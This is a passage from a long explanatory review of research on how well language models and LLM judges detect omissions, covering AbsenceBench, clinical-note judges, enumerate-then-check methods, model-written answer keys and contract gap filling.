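It did help. With the worded marker, the average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. The underscores helped somewhat less. The 35.7% improvement that the researchers report is a relative gain averaged over both markers and all three models, and it amounts to about 16 points. (It can't be set directly against the 56.9, which is in points.)

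This result is consistent with the attention hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because the marker also shows where the text is missing. The model can read the line before the marker, find that line in the original, and copy what comes next. Scores should therefore rise under almost any explanation of the difficulty, including that models lose their place in long comparisons.

The copy also already had a token at each gap, because Fu and colleagues separated lines with newline characters, and one remained between the neighbours of a deleted line. That newline had a key, but it looked like every other newline. A placeholder adds a distinctive key, so it also shows where the deletion is. A cleaner experiment would put the same marker between every pair of lines, whether or not anything was missing, so that every gap had a position but the markers didn't reveal where the deletions were.

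GPT-4.1-mini scored only 50.4 on poems and 46.8 on pull requests even with the worded marker, so much of its difficulty must have had another cause. Prompt order also mattered. Claude's score on poems fell from 78.8 to 66.1 when the researchers moved the instructions from before the two documents to after them, with the gaps unchanged.

There is also some direct evidence that attention can register absence. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes "absence rules" in the first attention layer of a network. In one example, the token "twitter" draws attention away from another token and suppresses an internal signal, so the signal, when active, implicitly encodes that "twitter" is absent. The search for these rules was rough, and a network that has learned to react to one familiar word may still fail to detect that an arbitrary line of verse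 is missing. But the finding rules out the strongest version of the hypothesis, that attention cannot represent absence at all.

Fu and colleagues are inconsistent about how much they have shown. They write of a "fundamental limitation" in their abstract but call the attention account an "initial hypothesis" in their discussion, which is the better description. Some later work is less cautious. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of omissions in clinical notes, treats the placeholder experiment as confirmation of the attention account. It also points out that a reviewer can't use placeholders as a remedy, because anyone who knows where to put them has already found the gaps.

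### Later scores

In June 2026 the leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still had no model newer than 2025. A more recent result comes from *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether AI agents could rebuild published benchmarks from a description and used AbsenceBench as one of its five test cases. An agent wrote the code that loaded the documents, sent them to Claude 4 Sonnet and scored the replies. Claude answered from prompts, and the researchers do not mention it using a program to compare the texts.

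When the agent worked directly from the original paper, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6 on poems, 100 on number sequences and 44.7 on pull requests. Because the model is a transformer, its near-perfect scores on poems and number sequences are hard to reconcile with a fundamental limitation of transformers. Developers have released much stronger models since it came out in 2025.

The score depended heavily on how the researchers ran the test. In their first full run, the same model scored only 71.3 on all the documents pooled, because it stopped following the instructions on long prompts. They then split the work into chunks of 80 rows, checked that each chunk came back with the right number of rows in the right order, and reran the chunks that failed. The pooled score rose to 96.1. Rerunning chunks was legitimate because the researchers checked only the form of the answers, not their correctness.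 But the improvement over Fu and colleagues' results comes from better management of the task as well as a better model.

The pull-request score is only slightly better than the earlier best of 40.0 because Claude's precision was low. Its recall was 99.9%, so it found practically every deleted line. But its precision was only 28.8%, because it listed about 13 lines per pull request when fewer than four were missing.

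When the agent worked from a structured summary of the benchmark instead of the paper, it wrote a vaguer prompt, and Claude listed 26 lines per pull request and scored 23.4. The paper's own prompt tells the model to look only at changed lines and ignore the surrounding code. Code is also repetitive, and a deleted line may contain only a closing bracket, like several that remain. Fu and colleagues report only F1 for each kind of document, so the models they tested may have listed too many lines, as Claude did, or may have missed deletions.

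For someone who has the copy, a list that is too long is much less harmful than one that is too short. She can search the copy for each listed line and cross off any that are still there, but she has no reason to search for a deleted line that the model didn't list.

Benjelloun and colleagues also report that Claude got 63% of items exactly right. Since it made no mistakes on the 1,200 sequences, its rate on the poems and pull requests together works out to about 42%. A model can therefore have an F1 near 99 on long poems and still get a line wrong in many of them, which matters to a lawyer who needs a complete list of changes to a contract.

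### Why an ordinary program does better

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a simple program could solve all their tasks. Programmers use such programs, called diff tools, every day. If the only changes are deletions, the program needs just two bookmarks, one at the first line of the original and one at the first line of the copy. If the two lines match, it moves both bookmarks down a line. If they differ, it records the original's line as missing and moves only the original's bookmark.

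With the number sequences above, 117 matches 117. 121 doesn't match 125, so the program records 121 as missing and moves to the next number in the original. Then 125 matches 125, and 129 matches 129. The program checks each line of the original once, so a document twice as long takes about twice as long to check. It makes no errors on this kind of deletion.

A model that can run code can write this comparison program in a few lines, so a low score on AbsenceBench is a poor guide to what an AI agent with ordinary software tools would miss. An overseer who has both versions of a document should run the program first, then use the model to judge whether the deletions matter, because the program reports a lost comma and a lost early-repayment clause in the same way.

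The program works because the words that remain in the copy are exactly those of the original, in the same order. If the bank moves the clause to another page, a basic comparison shows a deletion and an addition. If the bank rewords every paragraph, the comparison shows that everything was deleted, even though the new offer may contain every term of the old one. Rebuilding the original line by line, as the reasoning models seem to have done, would fail for the same reason.

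AbsenceBench also tells the model that something may be missing, gives it the text to check against, and asks for a list, whereas many LLM judges only return a score. Fu and colleagues say their set-up may overestimate how well models would do in more natural conditions, and that solving it would not prove a model can handle omissions in general. A doctor's note may share almost no sentences with the transcript of the consultation, so a reviewer has to compare what the two documents mean to find an allergy the doctor left out.

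## Can a model notice omissions when it reviews a document against its source?

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the clinical notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Sebastian Fox and three colleagues at Composo, which builds AI evaluation tools, cite three audits of such notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians left 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts. When a summary was inaccurate, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information.

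Having a doctor check every note against the recording would defeat the purpose of the scribe, so companies use LLM judges, which read the transcript and the note and report any problems. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues published what is probably the most detailed test so far of whether these judges notice omissions.

### Making a note with a known gap

Researchers can score a scribe or a judge using notes that clinicians wrote for the same consultations, but those notes may contain omissions and errors of their own. Two public collections include such notes. PriMock57 has consultations between British clinicians and actors, and ACI-Bench has simulated American appointments. Fox and colleagues had a model audit 98 of these notes against their transcripts. It found at least one material discrepancy in every note, averaging 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. More than half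 of the discrepancies it listed were missing facts. In another kind of error, one note recorded "i think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis.

The audit is a harsh measure of the clinicians, because the auditor was strict and PriMock57's notes are short by design. But notes with that many gaps are a poor reference for scoring omissions, because a scribe would lose no points for leaving out an allergy that the clinician also left out.

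The researchers built their key from the transcripts instead. A model read each transcript without seeing a note and wrote a fact sheet listing the individual facts a good note should contain, each with a supporting quotation. Three more model calls looked for facts that were unsupported, trivial or drawn from outside the transcript. For 27 consultations, the people who wrote the scenario had also written their own list, and the model recovered 646 of their 650 facts. The model's lists were longer, with about 42 facts per consultation compared with 24 in the human lists, so a later pass picked out the core facts, which a note must include for a competent clinician not to call it deficient.

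A model then corrected each of the 98 reference notes to match its fact sheet, though 17 still failed the strictest check. The researchers used these clean notes to make 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. The error is an omission in 298 pairs and a commission in 202. The main results use 293 of the omissions, all the commissions and 112 clean notes.

Each omission has a severity grade. A fact is critical if losing it could change the patient's care or create a safety risk, as with a drug allergy. It is supporting if the loss only weakens the record, as with the patient's occupation, and peripheral if the loss has no clinical consequence. Models need written rules to grade severity consistently. Two models grading without rules agreed barely more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while a different pair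 given rules reached 0.66.

The pairs also record the surviving trace, which is what remains of the removed fact elsewhere in the note. Of the 293 omissions, 150 leave no trace, 86 leave a fragment, and 57 leave a full restatement.

Removing a fact completely was surprisingly difficult. A panel of models rejected 55 of the 126 attempts, or 44%. In 29 of the rejected notes the panel could still find the fact in some form, and 28 no longer read naturally. The edit had also destroyed some other fact in 18 notes, and in 15 it had deleted text that didn't state the target fact at all. (Many notes failed on more than one count.)

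The main reason is that clinical notes repeat information. A symptom may appear in the history and again in the reasoning behind the diagnosis. About a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place, and so did about half of the critical facts that the researchers thought a scribe might get wrong.

Anyone building a similar test should therefore search the whole document for restatements before treating a fact as gone. If they delete one sentence about an allergy but miss another, the answer key will mark a judge wrong for passing the note, even though the judge may be right. Simple targets also help. Some of Fox and colleagues' targets were compound, such as "the past surgical and medical history", which makes it hard to tell which sentences state them. They also found that the model checking the removal should see only the edited note. When it also had the transcript,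 it rejected good removals because the fact still appeared there.

### Judges that catch changes and miss gaps

Most of the tests used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge, with no reasoning and a short limit on its answer. Fox and colleagues varied three things, which gave eight designs: whether the prompt asked only about faithfulness (does the transcript support everything in the note?) or also about completeness; whether the judge answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10; and whether they asked once or combined eight answers.

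The main measure is paired discrimination, which is how often the judge scores the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counted as half. A judge that scores at random gets 0.5. The best design scored the note with the omission lower in 43% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in 41%, for a paired discrimination of about 0.63.

| The judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired, commissions | Paired, omissions | Detection rate, omissions | False-alarm rate |
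|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
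| Both | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Across the eight designs, paired discrimination ranges from 0.79 to 0.94 on commissions and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The lowest omission scores are weaker evidence that judges can't notice omissions, because in four of the designs the judge was not asked about completeness. If a judge checks only whether the transcript supports the note, omissions don't count against the note. In the four designs where the judge was asked about completeness, scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.63, which is still poor.

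The commissions are also more often critical (at least 189 of 202) than the omissions (151 of 293). But the best design reaches 0.683 on critical omissions, compared with 0.939 on commissions, so severity explains only a little of its lower performance on omissions.

Paired discrimination overstates how well a judge would do in a clinic, where nobody has a perfect version of the note to compare. The results in the last two columns are closer to real use, and they are worse. The two designs with a yes-or-no question about completeness flagged about 41% of notes with an omission, but they also flagged 32% of the clean ones. The designs based on scores flagged very few notes of either kind.

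When Fox and colleagues reran two of the designs with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the better one scored 0.961 on commissions and 0.683 on omissions. The asymmetry is therefore not peculiar to GPT-5.4. But Gemini flagged 19.9% of the notes with an omission at a false-alarm rate of only 2.1%, so the near-total failure on single notes does depend on the model. (Both companies have since released stronger ones.)

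### Remedies that mostly change how often the judge complains

The eight designs differ in three choices, each of which is a common remedy. On average, asking about completeness raised paired discrimination on omissions by 0.052, asking for a score raised it by 0.053, and asking eight times raised it by 0.036. Asking about completeness also made the judge flag more clean notes.

A side experiment on 300 medical texts from MEDEC, a collection in which physicians had labelled the errors, shows this effect more clearly. None of the errors is an omission. With "AND complete" and a clause about omissions added to the prompt, the judge flagged 96.8% of the flawed texts, up from 87.8%, and 72.9% of the correct ones, up from 52.8%. It did not get better at telling the two groups apart.

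One change of wording did improve detection. The prompt for Composo's own commercial judge included the line "Omissions are NOT errors." Deleting that line lowered the detection rate slightly, from 16.4% to 13.1%, but adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised it to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1% throughout. Even with the new instruction, paired discrimination was only 0.556. A hospital that relies on a judge like this should read its prompt, because the prompt may exclude the most common kind of error.

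Fox and colleagues also searched for a better prompt automatically, using GEPA, a method in which one model reads examples of another model's mistakes and rewrites its instructions, keeping the versions that score better. In the main search, one target was a prompt for checking individual facts, which grew from 564 characters to 3,183 characters of sensible clinical advice. The new prompt raised paired discrimination by 0.052 on the 20 consultations used to select it, but lowered it by 0.023 on 47 consultations that weren't used in the search. The initial gain came from eight pairs that improved and three that got worse, so it was probably luck.

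Letting the judge reason before answering helped more. On the same 47 consultations, reasoning raised the score for a plain prompt asking about faithfulness and completeness from 0.570 to 0.670. It raised the score for a longer hand-written prompt with eight worked examples only from 0.635 to 0.649. Reasoning also improved the scores on commissions, so the gap between the two kinds of error did not close.

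This changes how to interpret the failed searches, because they ran every candidate prompt without reasoning. The winning prompt from the first search instructed the judge to list the transcript's facts before looking for them in the note, which a model can't do if it has to answer immediately. When the researchers reran the same prompt with reasoning, its paired discrimination rose from 0.546 to 0.669, and it became one of the two methods that worked.

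### Listing the facts first

The other successful method is enumerate-then-check, which Fox and colleagues designed themselves. The reviewer decides what the note should contain before seeing it.

A model first lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation. The software stops with an error if this model's prompt contains any text from the note. A second model removes unsupported and duplicate facts, which leaves about 38, and grades each one for severity. In a third call, a model receives the note and the numbered list and decides whether the note contains each fact fully, partly or not at all. This call omits the severity grades, in case they influence how thoroughly the model searches. The system then rechecks every fact marked absent, and counts it as present only if it can quote the words in the note that state it. This recheck restored about a quarter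 of the absent facts but made no measurable difference to how well the system separated flawed notes from clean ones.

Finally, if a critical fact is missing, the system flags the note and identifies the fact, so a doctor can check directly whether the note records the clindamycin allergy.

*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) applied the same general idea earlier. It used GPT-4 to list the facts in a doctor-patient conversation, find the ones missing from a summary, and weight each missing fact by its relevance to the possible diagnoses. In one example, the patient complains of fatigue. The summary loses 1 point for omitting her low haemoglobin and 0.1 for omitting her trip to Vermont, although the trip could be crucial if the doctor suspected Lyme disease.

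To handle cases like that, Schumacher and colleagues gave each fact a second weight for how much it adds to the other evidence. If three facts all point to inflammation, each gets a weight of 1/3, since a doctor could infer the inflammation from the other two. If eating iceberg lettuce is the only fact that points to a Listeria infection, it gets a weight of 1. The penalty for each missing fact is the larger of its two weights, and the summary's total penalty is the sum. Three doctors agreed with the model 80.0% of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of the time on how much it mattered. They saw some of the model's answers before giving their own, which probably raised the agreement.

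### One missing fact among 38

The 38 verdicts, one for each fact, still have to be combined into one decision about the note. The usual approach is to average them. Suppose every fact counts equally and a partly recorded fact gets half a point. A note that omits a penicillin allergy and records the other 37 facts scores 37/38. A note that fully records 36 facts and partly records two minor ones also scores 37/38. No threshold on the average can flag the first note and pass the second.

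The same thing happened in the test. Clean notes averaged 0.953 and notes with an omission averaged 0.929, a small difference compared with the ordinary variation between notes. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6% using the same verdicts.

On the full set of notes, this rule has a detection rate of 24.6% and a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. Extending it to supporting facts raises detection to 59.0%, but it then flags 35.7% of clean notes, because good notes often leave such facts out.

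The evolved prompt, written by GEPA and run with reasoning, has the model do the listing and checking in a single answer and return a score out of 10. GPT-5.4 gave nearly all the clean notes a 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored lower. They ran the prompt three times on each note and took the majority verdict.

| | Enumerate-then-check | Evolved prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, all omissions | 24.6% | 36.9% |
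| Detection rate, critical omissions | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| What the flag consists of | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation | A score below 10 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 per run |

Fox and colleagues say the evolved prompt costs a tenth as much, but that is the cost of one run, and the 36.9% catch rate comes from three. A single run catches slightly more omissions, between 38.6% and 41.0%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2% to 9.8%. The prompt asks the model for both a score and a list of what is missing, but they evaluate only the score.

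The choice between the two methods depends on what happens after a note is flagged. The evolved prompt finds more of the flawed notes, while enumerate-then-check gives a busy doctor something specific to verify. The evolved prompt is also much better at detecting commissions, with a paired discrimination of 0.978, compared with 0.661 for the average of enumerate-then-check's per-fact verdicts. That average is less useful here because a note can contain every expected fact and also an invented one. Anyone using enumerate-then-check would therefore need a second judge to look for fabrications.

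### Is it the list or the separate verdicts?

Enumerate-then-check gives the judge a list of facts and makes it answer for each one separately. To see which change matters more, the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for a single score.

The plain judge had a paired discrimination of 0.570, which rose to 0.634 with the list. A simpler version of enumerate-then-check, with separate verdicts but no severity grades, reached 0.786. The list therefore accounts for about 30% of the improvement and the separate verdicts for the rest. This split is approximate because the result with the list comes from one run, and the plain judge's runs varied between 0.508 and 0.603. The single-score judge reached 0.699 with both the list and reasoning.

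A single score may work poorly partly because the judge hardly uses the scale. Even with the list, it gave only four different scores to 198 notes. A judge that notices one missing fact may still round the note up to 9, the same score it gives another note.

Breaking the task into smaller questions is not enough if the questions are general. G-Eval, a popular method that rates a text on several broad qualities, scored 0.568 on omissions. A checklist of about 25 items drawn from the transcript scored 0.647, and a cruder version of enumerate-then-check with about 62 facts scored 0.817. The last method is useless as it stands because its normal rule treats any missing fact as a fault, so it flags 98.7% of clean notes.

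### Did the test favour the method?

Fox and colleagues made their omissions by listing facts from a transcript and removing one. Enumerate-then-check uses the same model to list facts from the transcript, then looks for the missing one. This similarity probably gives the method an advantage.

The researchers reply that the crude version, which used its own prompts and a different model to extract the facts, did just as well on the same notes (0.801), and that the extraction model had recovered almost every fact on the human authors' lists. This is a good answer to the worry about shared models and prompts, but not to the broader worry that the test suits any method that lists facts from the transcript, because it defines an omission as a fact from the transcript that the note lacks. A doctor might think many of those notes were fine. The researchers call this the main unresolved question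 about their results, since no independent clinicians have labelled the omissions.

The researchers asked one physician to settle ten cases in which enumerate-then-check and the best ordinary judge disagreed. The physician didn't know which system had given which answer, and agreed with enumerate-then-check in all ten. However, the physician was one of the paper's authors and had designed the test, and in six of the cases enumerate-then-check had simply identified the fact the researchers had removed.

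The same physician was less convinced by the severity grades. Of ten facts flagged as critical, the physician independently gave only one that grade, but gave it to six after reading the model's reasons. All ten were at least worth recording. In a companion study, an outside clinician applied the same grading rules and matched the existing grades on 9 of 12 findings, but nobody outside the team has checked the judges' verdicts.

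Composo also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells evaluation tools, including one of the judges in the test, and it designed the enumerate-then-check method. The researchers disclose this and have published the prompts, model versions and test verdicts. The results don't favor the company, whose commercial judge scored 0.518 on omissions and whose new method caught fewer of them than a prompt written by a program. But a company that sells alternatives to ordinary judges still benefits from evidence that ordinary judges don't work, so an independent team should repeat the test.

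### What happens on real notes

The companion study collected notes from three commercial scribes, and a panel of models verified the errors in them. Fox and colleagues ran their best ordinary judge and both new methods on 87 of these notes that had a verified omission and 174 in which the panel had found no errors. They kept the thresholds from the original test.

| Method | Test notes: detection / false alarms | Real notes: detection / false alarms |
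|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% / 6.5% | 29.9% / 9.8% |
| Enumerate-then-check | 24.6% / 2.7% | 51.7% / 22.4% |
| Evolved prompt | 36.9% / 6.2% | 85.1% / 44.2% |

The thresholds from the original test don't transfer to real notes. In that test, a clean note matched its fact sheet and a flawed one differed by a single fact. Real notes leave out more. Enumerate-then-check marked an average of 2.0 facts as absent from each real note, compared with 1.1 in the test. The evolved prompt gave a perfect 10 to only 56% of the notes that the panel had cleared, so flagging every note below 10 no longer made sense.

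Some of the false alarms may be real omissions that the panel missed, so these rates are upper limits. With a lower threshold, the evolved prompt caught 32.2% of the omissions at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. That is better than the ordinary judge, but by much less than the original test suggested, and the researchers chose the new threshold using the same notes they tested it on. A hospital would have to set its own threshold using notes that someone had already checked.

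No threshold has been shown to keep enumerate-then-check's false alarms below 10% on real notes, but its explanations did better. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of those 45 it named what appears to be the same missing fact as the panel. The researchers matched the two descriptions by their shared words, so the count is rough, but it is the best evidence that the method works outside a test modeled on the method itself.

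### Facts that the note states twice

Both methods almost always miss the omission when the main statement of a fact is gone but the note restates it elsewhere, and more reasoning didn't help. Enumerate-then-check flagged none of the 57 notes like this, and the evolved prompt flagged four.

It is debatable whether an omission should be flagged when the missing information still appears elsewhere in the note. If a note's history no longer mentions an examination finding but its plan still does, a doctor who reads the whole note will see it. Fox and colleagues respond that in 55 of 61 such pairs, the remaining statement is under a different heading, so someone who reads only the relevant section would miss it. They also acknowledge that in 37 of the 61, it is in the assessment and plan, which most readers would presumably look at.

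The published prompts help explain the result. The simpler version of enumerate-then-check instructs its checker to count a fact as present even if the note records it "in an unexpected section". The evolved prompt instructs the judge not to penalise a note for recording a fact once instead of every time somebody said it. A judge that follows either instruction should pass most of these notes. The researchers suggest checking each section separately, which would turn the problem into one of misplaced facts. That seems right, but it would also require someone to decide which facts belong in which section.

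### How doctors compare

Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Joshua Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked physicians to review them. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. The two new methods had roughly the same detection rate on the test notes, but that was a different task, and Fox and colleagues did not test doctors on it.

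The physicians missed both kinds of error equally often, although the psychology experiments with missing symbols and missing branches suggest that people also find omissions harder to notice. This is only one study of patient messages, but it suggests that the large gap between commissions and omissions comes from how LLM judges work. It also suggests that a human reviewer is not a safe fallback, since the physicians missed at least two-thirds of both.

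A separate team got a similar result for LLM judges on another medical task. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to identify incomplete answers from medical chatbots, using two sets of answers that clinicians had already assessed. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a judge ranks a randomly chosen incomplete answer as worse than a randomly chosen complete one. It ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read more than 90% of all the answers. Worked examples and more detailed scoring guides changed how many answers the judges flagged but not how well they ranked them, and a model with extra biomedical training did no better.

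DeLucia and colleagues also compared the reasons models and clinicians gave for calling an answer incomplete. When both called an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time and entirely different ones in 30.2% of cases. A clinical note can be checked against a transcript, which can show whether the patient mentioned an allergy, but there is no such record of what a chatbot's answer should have included. A model and a clinician can therefore agree that something is missing from the answer while expecting it to include different things.

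## Where does the list of expected content come from when there is no source?

Enumerate-then-check worked on clinical notes partly because a model could list the expected facts from a transcript. A warehouse's safety plan has no such source, so a reviewer who wants to check it the same way needs to get the list from somewhere else. The easiest way is to ask a language model to write it.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write out a complete set of right answers. It compares this with an easier use of the same knowledge, judging whether a single candidate belongs to the set. All four of its tasks can be scored without another model.

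Two of the tasks have exact answers. In one, the model sees 15 English words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". In the other, it sees some whole numbers and a rule such as "is prime". For both, it either lists everything that fits or answers yes or no about a single item. The third task uses WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. The model reads a definition and an example sentence, then lists every word with that meaning or judges one word. For the fourth task, the model reads a description of a small program and either judges whether a given program is correct or writes tests that should accept every correct program and reject the rest.

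The main results are F1 scores for four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

| Parameters | Words, judging | Words, listing | Numbers, judging | Numbers, listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| 7 billion | 0.66 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 14 billion | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 72 billion | 0.77 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

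On the words, the gap is 0.34 for the smallest model and between 0.25 and 0.29 for the others. Larger models do better at both judging and listing, so the gap doesn't close. The largest model judged practically every number correctly, but when listing numbers it left out or wrongly included enough of them to score only 0.79.

The other two tasks also show gaps, but these are harder to interpret. For the definition "something that serves as a model or a basis for making copies", WordNet lists "archetype", "original" and "pilot". The 14-billion-parameter model missed "pilot", and it lost marks for answering "prototype" and "template", which most English speakers would probably accept. On the programs, tests written by the Qwen2.5 models accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct solutions. These tests mostly expected wrong outputs or required behaviour that the description never mentioned. A checklist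 can also include items that are wrong or were never required, and these produce false alarms.

### The model can state the rule

The researchers also asked the model to write the rule as a short Python function that accepts words with a double letter, instead of listing the words itself. They ran the function on the list, and the F1 scores were between 0.98 and 0.999 for all three model sizes they tried. So the models could write the rule but had trouble listing every word that fits it.

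This control is easier than it may look because the prompt states the rule and the model only has to translate it. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether models can work out a rule from examples. For a reviewer, the nearest equivalent is a document type governed by a written regulation, which the model can use instead of its memory of typical documents.

The format of the answer mattered too. When the 72-billion-parameter model had to say yes or no to every word in a single answer, it scored 0.71, almost the same as when it judged the words one at a time (0.72) and far above its score when it listed words freely (0.48). Much of the weakness at that size therefore disappears if the model has to judge each candidate, but someone has to supply the candidates.

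The models in all of these results answered immediately. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.1's score for listing words rose from 0.67 to 0.98, and Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 0.88 to 0.96. That closed the gap for GPT-5.1 and nearly closed it for Opus, presumably because a model that can write notes can apply the rule to each word in turn. On program tests, reasoning raised Opus's score from 0.65 to 0.86 but didn't help GPT-5.1.

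Unfortunately, Chen and colleagues didn't try reasoning on the synonyms. A list of hazards for a warehouse is more like a list of synonyms than a list of words with double letters, because no short rule generates it and nobody has laid out the candidates.

### An omission gives the reviewer nothing to challenge

Someone can review a model's list in case it is incomplete, but Chen and colleagues argue that this review works much better in one direction than the other.

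Suppose a reviewer is checking a list of warehouse hazards that contains theft, flooding, staff shortages and meteorites. She has an adviser who always answers correctly when she asks whether a particular hazard belongs on the list. She asks about the four entries and learns that meteorites should be removed. But she learns that fire is missing only if she thinks to ask about it, so the adviser is little help in finding omissions.

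More formally, call the written list $\hat S$, and take two possible correct lists, $S_1$ and $S_2$, that agree about everything on it:

$$S_1\cap\hat S=S_2\cap\hat S$$

Suppose the lists $S_1$ and $S_2$ are identical except that $S_2$ also includes toxic gas. Unless the reviewer names toxic gas, the adviser gives her the same answers whichever list is correct, so she can't certify that $\hat S$ is complete.

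The argument applies to people as much as to models, but a reviewer can still notice an omission, and she may well think of fire. The argument fails if she can check every possible candidate, as she could with 15 words. If someone tells her that the correct list has five entries, she knows that something is missing, though not what.

A review that only removes entries can raise a list's precision but not its recall. Chen and colleagues report a similar pattern in a set of school test questions, where a commercial grader marked 316 answer keys as faulty for missing answers and 33 for wrong ones. When they ran the grader again, it repeated only a quarter of its "fail" verdicts on such questions, so the ratio is weak evidence.

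Better evidence comes from an experiment with 240 synonym lists. A model reviewed each list in three versions: complete, with two wrong words added, and with two correct words removed.

| Reviewer | Added words caught | Removed words restored | Words struck from each complete list | Words added to each complete list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 71% | 10% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 86% | 15% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
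| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 86% | 38% | 1.1 | 5.5 |

The two smaller models caught planted extras six or seven times as often as planted omissions. Some of that success came from indiscriminate deletion, since the 7-billion-parameter model deleted an average of two words from complete lists, which had only three to eight. The largest model restored more of the missing words, but it also added more than five words to lists that needed none, though some of these were perhaps real synonyms that WordNet lacks.

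GPT-5.1 looked much more balanced as a reviewer. It caught 94% of the extras and 64% of the omissions on the word lists, and 86% and 57% on the synonyms. But it also added something to 54% of the complete word lists and 84% of the complete synonym lists. Chen and colleagues subtract these false-alarm rates from the detection rates. For omissions, this leaves 0.09 on the word lists, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and −0.27 on the synonyms.

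The subtraction seems too harsh for the synonyms. Any added word counts as a false alarm, but a catch requires the exact word the researchers removed, and a reviewer is unlikely to guess "pilot" by chance. So GPT-5.1 didn't necessarily do worse than guessing, despite the negative figure, but its suggested additions are still poor evidence that the list was incomplete.

### What a bad answer key costs in training

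Developers increasingly use model-written lists as answer keys in reinforcement learning. If the key omits a correct answer, the model being trained gets no reward for giving it.

Chen and colleagues measured how much performance is lost by using a model-written key. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model twice on the same task, once with a key written by the 14-billion-parameter model and once with the reference key. In the synonym task, the smaller model had to give one word with a stated meaning. In the number task, it had to give one whole number that fitted a rule, such as being between 20 and 80 and divisible by 3 or 5.

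| Task | Right answers in the model-written key | Accuracy before training | After training, model-written key | After training, reference key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 51% | 56.7% | 72.6% | 91.1% |
| Numbers | 93% | 88.8% | 95.3% | 97.2% |

Training with the model-written key scored 18.5 points lower on synonyms and 1.9 lower on numbers than training with the reference key, and it did worse in all six repetitions of each experiment. The synonym result needs two qualifications. First, WordNet supplied both the reference key and the final marks, so one of the two models had trained on the same answers used to grade it. Second, omissions were probably the smaller part of the problem. Before training, the model-written key left out about 11% of the correct answers the model gave, while about a quarter of the answers the key rewarded were wrong according to WordNet.

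The number task has exact answers and a key with very few wrong entries, so 1.9 points is a better estimate of the drop caused by omissions alone. The drop is small because the key was nearly complete. Either way, a developer with only the model-written key would see scores rise during training and have no sign that anything was missing.

### Filling a gap that somebody has marked

Arbel and Hoffman's study of contracts, *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), gives a much more favourable picture of what models know about missing text. They took real contracts, hid a clause the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to predict what it said.

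In one contract, an injured worker had hired a law firm for a share of any compensation. The researchers hid the clause on settlements and described a dispute: the day after signing, the worker accepted $60,000 from his employer without telling the lawyers. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose one of four answers to whether he owed the lawyers anything. (Under the hidden clause, he owed their full share.)

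Across three such contracts, six models chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 59% for practising lawyers and 55% for lay readers. Guessing would give 25%. The models scored 87% on another 119 commercial contracts, most of them filed in 2026.

Much of this success came from knowing what contracts usually say. Given only the titles of the three contracts and the disputes, the models still scored 68%. On the larger set, they were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual legal or commercial arrangement and 59.8% when it didn't, although a model decided which clauses were usual. All six models failed on the same five contracts, each of which reversed a common arrangement. One let a licensee pass on its rights to anyone without asking. Asking several models is therefore a weak safeguard against a wrong expectation they share.

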